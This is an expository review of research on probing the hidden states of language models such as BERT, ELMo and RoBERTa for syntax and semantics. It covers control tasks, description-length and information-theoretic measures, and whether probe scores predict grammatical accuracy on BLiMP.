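Much of the information that helped the probe also came from nearby words. Giving word embeddings access to two neighbours on each side closed 79% of the average gap between them and ELMo. The remaining gap was larger for coreference, proto-roles and the non-core roles, so ELMo's contribution there came mostly from more distant words. On dependency labels, ELMo's score fell by only 7 points as the linked words moved from adjacent to eight tokens apart, while the scores of probes limited to neighbouring words fell quickly.

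Wu, Peng and Smith (2020), in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, set a harder test than edge probing, which tells the probe which words to consider. Their probe had to find the links between words as well as label them. The targets were ordinary syntactic parses and semantic dependency graphs, which link words directly by meaning and skip words that add little. In a sentence about a technique that is impossible to apply to crops, a semantic graph links *apply* directly to both *technique* and *crops*.

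Raw scores on the two kinds of target are not comparable, so Wu and colleagues measured each against its own ceiling. For the ceiling, they trained a full parser and fine-tuned RoBERTa, the BERT variant they studied. The probe was a linear version of the same parser, with RoBERTa frozen.

| | Ceiling | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, syntax | 95.2 | 81.7 | 13.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, semantics | 94.2 | 70.7 | 23.5 |
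| RoBERTa-large, syntax | 95.3 | 77.7 | 17.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, semantics | 94.4 | 67.7 | 26.7 |

With RoBERTa-base, the share of sentences with every link and label correct fell from 50.3% to 13.9% for syntax and from 48.5% to 3.1% for semantics.

The larger model did worse on both. Its ceilings were slightly higher, so it probably didn't contain less information about sentence structure, and a linear probe probably just had more trouble extracting it. The same could be true of semantics, so the study does not show that RoBERTa lacks semantic structure. Wu and colleagues conclude only that pre-training does not bring semantics "to the surface". They also found that feeding semantic graphs into RoBERTa during fine-tuning consistently improved its results on language-understanding tasks. That fits with the model not having this information in an easily usable form, although the graphs came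 from a separate parser trained on human annotations.

### Do BERT's layers form a pipeline?

Before neural networks became standard, language software often worked in stages. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified semantic roles and coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, argued that BERT's layers follow the same order. If so, that would be a striking example of a network developing a structure that people find natural.

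They used edge probes that could draw on every layer at once. For each task, the probe learned a set of weights $s^{(0)},\dots,s^{(L)}$ that add up to one and replaced each token's hidden state with the weighted sum

$$h_i = \gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s^{(\ell)}h_i^{(\ell)}$$

where layer 0 is the embedding and $\gamma$ is a learned scale. The "centre of gravity" is the average layer number under these weights:

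$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\, s^{(\ell)}$$

With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 on layers 0 to 3, the weighted average of the layer numbers is (0 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.1) = 1.7.

Their other measure, the "expected layer", is the average layer number, weighted by how much adding each layer improves the score. Suppose a probe scores 70 with embeddings alone, 82 with layer 1 added, 88 with layer 2 and 90 with layer 3. The gains are 12, 6 and 2, so the expected layer is (12 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 20 = 1.5.

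As layers were added, probes on BERT-large identified parts of speech first, on average, then phrase types, dependency links, semantic roles and coreference, though the order could differ for individual sentences. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled *toronto* as a place. Once later layers had been added and the probes identified Toronto as the thing that got "smoked", they changed the label to an organisation, which is correct because the sentence is about a sports team.

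Jawahar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training a separate probe on each layer of BERT-base, using the ten tasks from Conneau and colleagues. They reported surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Surface features did fade. The score for sentence length fell from 96.2% at layer 3 to 69.5% at layer 12, 21 points lower than with an untrained BERT. Training had apparently replaced this information with something more useful.

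The evidence that semantics comes after syntax was much weaker. Probes for the sequence of main phrases, a syntactic task, peaked at layer 7. Probes for subject and object number, which counted as semantic tasks, peaked at layers 6 and 7. Tense probes scored between 89.5% and 90.0% at every layer from 5 to 12, so their best layer means very little.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested both claims statistically. For Jawahar and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between a task's level and its best layer was 0.60, but only 0.27 without the two surface tasks. This is partly due to the labels, since number and tense are arguably grammatical rather than semantic, as Niu and colleagues agree. Relabelling them would remove some of the evidence against a pipeline, but also most of the semantic tasks meant to support it.

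For BERT-large, the classical order correlated strongly with the expected layer (0.93) but only weakly with the centre of gravity (0.32), and the weaker correlation could easily be chance with only eight tasks. Niu and colleagues also objected to the expected layer as a measure. The most semantic tasks improved a little at nearly every layer, and the average position of evenly spread improvements is always near the middle of the network. A task can therefore look "later" than parsing only because its improvements are more spread out. In six of the eight tasks, the first layer gave the largest single improvement.

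Niu and colleagues then built a probe that could weight layers and words differently for every sentence, and trained it with 20 random seeds. The probe again relied on lower layers for surface tasks, but the layers it used for syntactic and semantic tasks were nearly impossible to tell apart. The layers it relied on also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tasks, while the words it relied on were much more stable. To identify tense, it used the verb or the piece that carries the verb's ending, such as "##ed". BERT's organisation may be better described by which word holds a piece of information than by which layer does.

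The evidence fits gradual, overlapping stages better than it fits a pipeline, and work on a much larger model points the same way. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 without training probes. They paired sentences with others that had the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", and also paired sentences with paraphrases. For each kind of pairing, they measured how well the sentences' neighbours in the space of hidden states matched those of their partners, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that nearest neighbours coincide.

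Similarity between sentences with matching syntax was above 0.7 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases started low, rose in the central layers and stayed high almost to the end. So meaning does build up later, but syntactic similarity remains high as it does. The method may partly explain the syntactic result, because it lined up the last six tokens of each sentence in order. Averaging the tokens instead lowered the similarity, although it stayed above 0.4. A sequence of parts of speech is also only a rough measure of syntax. "She opened the box with a knife" has the same sequence as "He knew the author of the book", but the final phrase belongs with the verb in the first sentence and with the noun in the second.

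Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether DeepSeek-V3 represents syntax and meaning separately. They averaged a sentence's translations into six languages to get a vector for its meaning, then removed that direction from the original sentence's representation. This left the measured syntax nearly unchanged, but removing a similar average for syntax did more damage to meaning. The separation is real but asymmetric. They measured the effects only on their own similarity scores, so the results don't show how removing either vector would change the model's output.

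### Watching a tree take shape

An expected layer for "parsing" does not distinguish between parts of the tree. *Derivational Probing* (2025) does so by combining the expected layer with Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. At each layer, it builds a tree from all the hidden states up to and including that layer, then scores the links inside phrases separately from the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", *positive–reviews* is a link inside a phrase, while *film–received* links the main verb to its subject.

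The experiments used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases emerged first and the frame later. In GPT-2, the two developed at about the same rate. This may be because GPT-2's hidden state for *film* cannot contain anything about *received*, which comes later in the sentence. *Derivational Probing* treats its GPT-2 results as secondary for much the same reason, since its method follows a sentence through the layers rather than from left to right.

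The claim that BERT assembles syntax from the bottom up is more specific than the claim that syntax is in the middle layers, and it describes a process similar to how some conventional parsers work. But the evidence is limited to what a probe can extract at each layer. A syntactic link could become decodable at layer 5 because BERT assembled it there, or because layer 5 converted information that was already present into a form the probe can use.

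Jawahar and colleagues' results on subject-verb agreement show that a probe can miss information that a hidden state contains. They trained probes to predict whether a masked verb was singular or plural from its hidden state. With four attractors between subject and verb, the probe on the last layer was right only 46% of the time. Yet Goldberg had found that BERT itself predicted the correct verb form in about 97% of such sentences, and BERT computes that prediction from the last layer's hidden state.

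*Derivational Probing* begins to connect decodable structure with behaviour. It compared sentences in which BERT ranked the correct verb form higher with sentences in which it ranked the wrong form higher, using examples like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". When BERT-base failed, the frame of the sentence had tended to emerge too early, before the subject phrase was complete, whereas in BERT-large's failures it had tended to emerge too late. Both results would make sense if there were a best time to assemble the frame, but each model made fewer than 20 errors in 1,000 sentences. The difficulty of a sentence might also explain both the timing and the error. To test whether the timing causes the errors, researchers would have to shift it and see whether the verb changes.

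## Tests of the probes themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned rather than how the model organises its concepts. A probe with enough capacity could learn that *dog* is a noun just by recognising the word, even if the model had nothing like a category of nouns. It could also rely on simple cues, such as which words often occur together. Untrained networks had also achieved high scores, which strengthened this worry, and from 2019 several groups began testing the probes.

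### Arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on labels that no language model could have learned. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that *dog* might always count as an adverb and *run* as a preposition. The random label of *run* is the same in every sentence, whereas its real label depends on context (compare "a run" and "they run"). A probe can therefore succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

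There is a limit to the score a probe can reach by memorising, because it cannot learn the arbitrary label of a word that was not in its training data. If 95% of the words in a test text had appeared in training, and guesses were correct for a tenth of the others, the best possible score would be 95 + 0.5 = 95.5%.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, using 45 parts of speech.

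| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the arbitrary one, so almost all its extra capacity is useful only for memorising. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, mostly failed to help.

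The control task for parsing gave each word a fixed, arbitrary link, either to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but found only 89.0% of the real links, so the more selective probe may miss some of the syntax.

Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), and they did nearly as well from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings (96.3%). But the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Probes had more trouble recognising individual words from the second layer, so their success there probably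 depended more on information about parts of speech.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe *could* have memorised the real labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also objected that control tasks look nothing like language. No word in a control task is ever ambiguous, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. They asked why memorisation should count against a probe, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

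Hidden states can carry some information about the arbitrary labels, because each label depends only on the word, and hidden states usually encode which word they belong to. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this problem after testing a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on arbitrary parts of speech, making it the least selective in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

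### Counting bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its example, Alice and Bob both have the same hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a simple pattern connects the hidden states to the labels, she can use it to shorten the message.

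In the "online" version of the method, Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{b=2}^{m}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } b}\log_2 q_{b-1}(\ell_j\mid h_j)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $K$ is the number of possible labels, $m$ is the number of blocks, $h_j$ is a hidden state with label $\ell_j$, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe after training on all the blocks before block $b$. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap.

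Suppose there are 100 words and four possible labels. Without a probe, each label takes 2 bits to send, so all 100 take 200 bits. Alice uses 20 bits to send the first ten labels. If the pattern is simple, a probe trained on those ten might give each remaining correct label a probability of 0.9. The other 90 labels would then take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 34 bits. If the labels are arbitrary and every word is new, the probe learns nothing useful and the total stays at 200 bits.

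A second version, the variational code, has Alice send the probe itself along with the labels, so a complicated probe makes the message longer.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large neural probe. At ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the arbitrary labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Accuracy was higher on the arbitrary labels for eight of the ten probe designs tested, while the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Code length improves on selectivity because it gave a sensible answer without anyone having to tune the probe.

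They then compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the trained word embeddings had random weights. The table gives online code lengths in kilobits for seven edge-probing tasks, using the first layer of each network.

| Task | Embeddings only | Random layer | Trained layer | Accuracy, random and trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 95.7%, 97.8% |
| Phrase types | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 77.6%, 86.4% |
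| Dependency links | 175 | 106 | 74 | 90.3%, 94.0% |
| Named entities | 40 | 35 | 27 | 93.5%, 95.0% |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 | 84.4%, 91.9% |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 | 90.7%, 92.9% |
| Relations | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 69.1%, 75.2% |

Training shortened the code for every task, and by much more than you would expect from the accuracies. For parts of speech, the code was a third shorter, while accuracy differed by 2 points. Still, mixing words together at random achieved 62% of the reduction in code length over bare embeddings for parts of speech, and 68% for dependency links.

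For semantic roles, the share was only 9%, which would mean that nearly all the benefit came from training. With the variational code, it was 57%, so the two codes give different estimates of how much of the structure comes from training. They nearly always rank the networks in the same order. The one exception was coreference in the second layer, where the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network.

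### Can a hidden state add information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues thought that the whole search for better-restrained probes was misguided. If probing is supposed to measure how much information a hidden state $R$ contains about a property $T$, the natural measure is mutual information:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Their difference is the mutual information. A probe can only underestimate it, because an imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty than $H(T\mid R)$. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however large the probe is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the hidden states encode the property or the probe has learned the task.

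Their next step is more damaging. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$ and nothing else. By a basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, no computation on $S$ can add information about $T$:

$$I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$$

BERT can lose information about a sentence only if different sentences produce the same hidden state. Each hidden state is a list of hundreds of real numbers, so an exact match is extremely unlikely. If it never happens, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the original sentence from its hidden state. The hidden states would then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences do, and no experiment is needed to show this.

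Probes can still measure how much a representation gains over a simpler one. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word embeddings that ignore context, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five. In the others the measured gain was zero or negative. A negative gain is impossible in theory, so it shows how far real probes are from perfect ones. For dependency labels, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

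That figure understates BERT's contribution. In English, the initial uncertainty about a dependency label was 4.48 bits. FastText reduced it to 1.00 bit and BERT to 0.45. The difference of 0.55 bits is 12% of the initial uncertainty but 55% of what remained with fastText.

The theorem seems right, but it applies equally to the unprocessed text and to a network with random weights, provided that the network gives different sentences different hidden states. It would therefore imply that training adds nothing. Mutual information is the wrong quantity for studying how a network organises information, because it does not depend on that organisation.

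*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the problem with encrypted messages. Intercepted messages contain a lot of information about an enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper therefore defines information relative to what a limited observer can compute. Under this definition, decryption creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds.

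Pimentel and colleagues accepted that BERT might make syntax easier to extract, and urged researchers to define "ease" properly. Ease of extraction is the strongest reply to their argument, and it matters for the network as well as for researchers, because each layer of a transformer is limited in what it can extract from the layer below. Attention starts with linear transformations of the hidden states, so information that a linear probe can find is also easy for the next layer to extract.

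Ease was hard to define. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) looked at the best accuracy achievable at each level of probe complexity. With the simplest probes, representations that only identify the word gave higher accuracy than BERT's at labelling parts of speech and dependency links. The tasks were part of the problem, since a dictionary that lists a label for each word gets 86% of English parts of speech right.

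Simple probes can't do much more than use the word's identity, which a code for the word itself provides most directly. BERT did much better when the task was to parse whole sentences. On a combined measure of accuracy and simplicity, it scored 0.57 in English, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the word code.

### Nonsense words and unneeded properties

A probe may also easily extract a property other than the one its name suggests. In "The dog chased the cat", a syntactic probe could link *dog* to *chased* because dogs often chase things. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such hints by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in test sentences with invented words, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The invented words kept the right endings and the correct parse trees stayed the same, so a probe that extracted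 only syntax should have done as well on these sentences as on the originals.

They trained two probes on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. One was a parser-like probe scored by UUAS, the share of the tree's links it recovers. Its score fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences, but with BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points.

The other was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored by the correlation between true and predicted tree distances. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that links each word to the next.

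These baselines are strong partly because there are far fewer possible trees when the links have no direction or label. Five words can form only 125 such trees, and some are much more common than others. With directions and 36 possible labels, five words can form over a billion.

The experiment shows that the probes' scores depended on meaning as well as syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that it doesn't show whether BERT's own representation of syntax depends on meaning. The probes were trained without nonsense sentences, and may have learned to use clues about meaning because they were available. A fairer test would train them on nonsense too, but there weren't enough invented words. Those words were also probably absent from BERT's training data. Goldberg's nonsense sentences used real words, which avoided this problem, and BERT did much better than chance on them.

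Even a probe that isolates the right property may detect information that the model does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. On new sentences, probes of an LSTM that averaged its hidden states still distinguished past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy, almost the same as for a network trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data (82.9%). Results were similar for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

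Control tasks would not have detected this, because the words that carried the property in the probes' test data were absent from the probes' training data. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word embeddings that the networks started with. With random embeddings instead, the score for tense fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The score was again nearly the same whether or not the networks' training data varied in tense.

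Ravichander and colleagues also trained an LSTM to judge whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it from the hidden states well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information.

None of these networks was a transformer, and the design would be hard to repeat with BERT because it is difficult to name a property of language that BERT's training makes irrelevant. Almost any property, including tense and number, helps predict missing words. The result does show that a probe can find a property the network doesn't need.

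### What shape of probe?

Most of this work assumed that the simplest probes are linear. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tried to derive the right family of probes from first principles. The last step of a language model is a linear function that turns hidden states into scores for possible words. Rotating, stretching or shifting all the final hidden states does not change the model's output if this function is adjusted to compensate. Lee and Kondor proved that, under standard assumptions, the final hidden states of two models with identical output scores can differ only in this way. The exact numbers in these states are therefore partly a matter of convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and what a family of probes can detect should not depend on that convention.

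They also required the family to be shallow, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. The only families that meet both conditions consist of all polynomials up to some chosen degree. Linear probes have degree 1. Degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of numbers, which covers the structural probe's squared distances. Neural probes with hidden layers don't qualify, and neither do probes that use only a few selected neurons.

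Products matter when a property depends on how two features combine. Let $a$ be the grammatical number of a subject and $b$ that of its verb, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The two agree when $ab = 1$. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can separate the agreeing cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from the disagreeing cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because both groups have the same midpoint. In an artificial version of this problem, linear probes scored 50.1% and quadratic probes scored 100%.

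Lee and Kondor found a similar pattern in hidden states from three small Pythia language models. They used linear probes to score subjects and verbs for various features, then trained a second probe to predict agreement from those scores. When the second probe could multiply two weighted sums, its AUROC was 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than that of a linear one (guessing gives 50 and a perfect probe 100).

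This shows that a linear probe can miss a relation even when the two features involved are each easy to find. It provides little evidence about whether Pythia itself checks agreement, because the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences and the model never processed them together.

The theory does not specify the probe's degree, and higher degrees need many more coefficients. For a hidden state of 768 numbers, a linear probe has 769 coefficients and a full quadratic probe has 296,065. In the agreement test, the full quadratic probe did worse than the one limited to a single product, apparently because it overfitted. The proof also covers only the final layer. Lee and Kondor note that middle layers, where probes find most of BERT's syntax, may have different symmetries and so need different probes.

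### Which links does the structural probe find?

An average score can also hide which grammatical relations a probe recovers well. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, broke down the structural probe's score by relation. The probe did best on relations such as the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary ("was eaten") and worst on links between clauses, such as the one between *burned* and *forgot* in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", although these are about as common.

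Three factors accounted for 74% of the variation between 42 relations in BERT-base. The first was the average distance between the two words in the sentence, on a logarithmic scale, with a coefficient of −0.252. Doubling the distance therefore lowers the predicted accuracy by about 0.252 × ln 2, or 17 percentage points, if the other factors stay the same. The second was how much this distance varied. The third was the diversity of the words at the head of the relation, such as the verbs that take a direct object, which Vigneaux and colleagues measured as

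$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

where $p(x)$ is how often the word $x$ is the head and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity between two words, from 0 to 1. Two equally common heads with nothing in common give a diversity of 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for each, and the diversity is only 0.15 bits. Each extra bit lowered the predicted accuracy by 8 points. The pattern was similar in four other models, the largest with 6 billion parameters.

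Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diversity as a limit on abstraction, because a general rule for direct objects should work as well for a varied set of verbs as for a uniform one. Comparing the two is more informative than reporting a single average. But the difficulty may lie in the probe, which has to fit every relation with one matrix and may have more trouble when the syntactic heads are scattered across the space of hidden states.

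The effect of distance is open to a similar doubt, because a probe that has to build a whole tree has more wrong candidates to choose from when the correct word is far away. Tenney and colleagues' edge probes, which were given the two words to label, lost much less accuracy with distance. Vigneaux and colleagues also caution that they have not shown the models use the encoding the probe detects.

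### Deciding what to look for

All these repairs depend on which shortcuts the researcher already suspects. Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes memorise words, so they designed their control task to guard against that. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) needed a control for position. Its probes predicted which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when patched in. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. The control tasks therefore assigned or shuffled labels by position instead of by word.

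A probe can pass a control for one shortcut while relying on another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, is therefore too generous in still presenting high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property.

*Conditional probing* (2021) makes the choice explicit. It measures how much usable information a hidden state adds to a baseline $B$:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,\phi(X))$$

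Here $Y$ is the property, $\phi(X)$ is the hidden state and $\mathcal V$ is the family of allowed probes. The researcher has to choose both $\mathcal V$ and the baseline $B$. Using word embeddings as the baseline measures what context adds, while using an earlier layer would measure what the later layer makes newly available.

Measuring description length also requires a choice. The variational code depends on which probes the researcher treats as simple before seeing any data, and *Pareto Probing* points out that a researcher could adjust this to favour almost any probe. Linear probes assume that a concept lies along straight directions, but some information in BERT does not. For example, a word's position in the sentence often follows a spiral. Tests that use nonsense sentences assume that syntax is separate from the meanings of words. If grammar consists partly of patterns that belong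 to particular verbs, a probe should score lower on invented verbs even when the representation is good.

Training a single probe for a concept assumes that the concept is unified, and the probe can succeed even when it isn't. Suppose a model encodes number in nouns as (1, 0) for plural and (−1, 0) for singular, and in verbs as (0, 1) and (0, −1). These are two separate encodings, but a linear probe with weights (1, 1) gives +1 for every plural and −1 for every singular. It would be perfectly accurate, and with only two weights it would have a short description and little capacity to memorise arbitrary labels. To discover the two encodings, a researcher has to suspect that nouns and verbs might differ and train a separate probe on each, as Lasri and colleagues did.

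## Comparing probe scores with model behaviour

If transformers rely on the parse trees that probes find in their hidden states, models with more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical mistakes. To check this, researchers need a test of grammar that doesn't involve a probe. The usual choice is BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs.

### BLiMP as a test of grammar

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical contrasts, generated from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not. Some pairs depend on sentence structure, such as "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?". Others depend on a particular word, such as "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark". The majority choice of 20 people matched the intended answer for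 96.4% of the pairs they checked, and individuals matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5%. It did better than individual people on reflexives like *themselves* (99.6% against 97.5%) but much worse on contrasts like the one about bikes (70.6% against 84.9%).

Comparing sentences in pairs may seem like an odd way to test grammar, since people can judge a sentence by itself. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why it makes sense. They treat the probability of a sentence $s$ as depending on the message $m$ that someone wants to express and on whether they express it grammatically ($g=1$) or with an error ($g=0$):

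$$P(s)=\sum_{m,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

Suppose one message in a thousand is about the moon emerging, one in a million is about several moons emerging, and speakers leave the "s" off the verb one time in a hundred. "The moon emerge" then has a probability of about 1 in 100,000, ten times that of the grammatical "The moons emerge". GPT-2 also assigns the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. No probability cut-off could separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones in such cases. But "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" express the same message, so the difference between their probabilities mostly reflects grammar.

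*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had argued that implausibility does no harm, because it affects both sentences in a pair equally. The lack of variety is a more serious problem, since a model might pass 1,000 similar pairs by relying on one narrow pattern.

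### Do better trees go with better grammar?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared probe scores with BLiMP accuracy in 32 open models, from a 14-million-parameter ELECTRA to 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The set included GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, but not BERT itself.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntax probes on *Wall Street Journal* sentences. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, limited to 256 dimensions. The second, the orthogonal probe, rotates the hidden state and then rescales each dimension, so it can use all of them. The third, the head-word probe, predicts which word each word depends on, which also gives the direction of the link. For each model, they chose a layer where the probes worked well and applied them to the acceptable sentence in every BLiMP pair.

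A better model might have hidden states that are more useful for every purpose, which would raise both its probe and BLiMP scores even if parse trees had nothing to do with its grammar. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe to predict how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings that ignores context. They used only pairs with the same part of speech so that the control would not pick up grammatical categories.

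They then fitted a straight line to the 32 models:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{probe score}$$

| Probe | Slope ($\beta_1$) | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, on the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

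A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose trees are 10 points more accurate scores on average 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. If there were no relationship, a slope at least this far from zero would occur 11.7% of the time. Tree accuracy explains about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores, as measured by adjusted $R^2$, which can fall below zero because it corrects for chance. The control, which has nothing to do with parse trees, predicted BLiMP accuracy about as well as the structural probe and better than the head-word probe.

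Agarwal and colleagues also tested 13 types of grammatical phenomenon separately, and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. Only anaphor agreement, which covers reflexives like *themselves*, had a significant relationship with tree accuracy. The slope was 0.165 for the structural probe (p = 0.019, adjusted $R^2$ = 0.268) and 0.173 for the orthogonal probe (p = 0.002, adjusted $R^2$ = 0.364).

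There are three reasons to doubt this exception. The head-word probe showed no such relationship, although it measures much the same thing. The control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms such as *broke* and *broken* (adjusted $R^2$ = 0.299), so an isolated correlation can appear where syntax does not explain it. Because GPT-2 was already nearly perfect on anaphor agreement, a few weak models could have produced the slope. However, the relationship remained significant when Agarwal and colleagues added the control to the regression (p = 0.040), so whatever the control measures does not explain it.

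For subject-verb agreement, the structural probe's slope was −0.108 and far from significant. This is more surprising than the overall result, because a model that used a parse tree for anything would presumably use it to find a verb's subject.

### Finding the link that matters

A whole-tree score includes many links that don't affect the contrast being tested. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", only the link between *prints* and *aggravate* determines the form of the verb. Agarwal and colleagues used four difficult sets of sentence pairs, two on agreement and two on questions, to check whether the structural probe found the critical link in the same sentences where the model passed the pair. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

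How often the probe's and model's results match depends on how hard each task is, as well as on how closely the results are related. Suppose the probe finds the link in 80% of sentences and the model passes 50% of pairs. The results would match 50% of the time if they were unrelated, and at most 70% of the time if they were as closely related as possible. You would therefore expect a rate near 50% if there were no relationship, but on pairs this hard, that rate does not rule out a moderate one.

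Another test avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. For each of the 67 sets, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the trees were more accurate for sentences from pairs the model passed than from pairs it failed. Only eight sets showed a significant difference for at least five of the 32 models.

### What the null result leaves open

With 32 models, the slope estimate is imprecise. The reported slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30, so a 10-point improvement in tree accuracy could still correspond to a 3-point improvement on BLiMP. The models' BLiMP scores may also be too similar to show a clear relationship. None of the models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the largest models.

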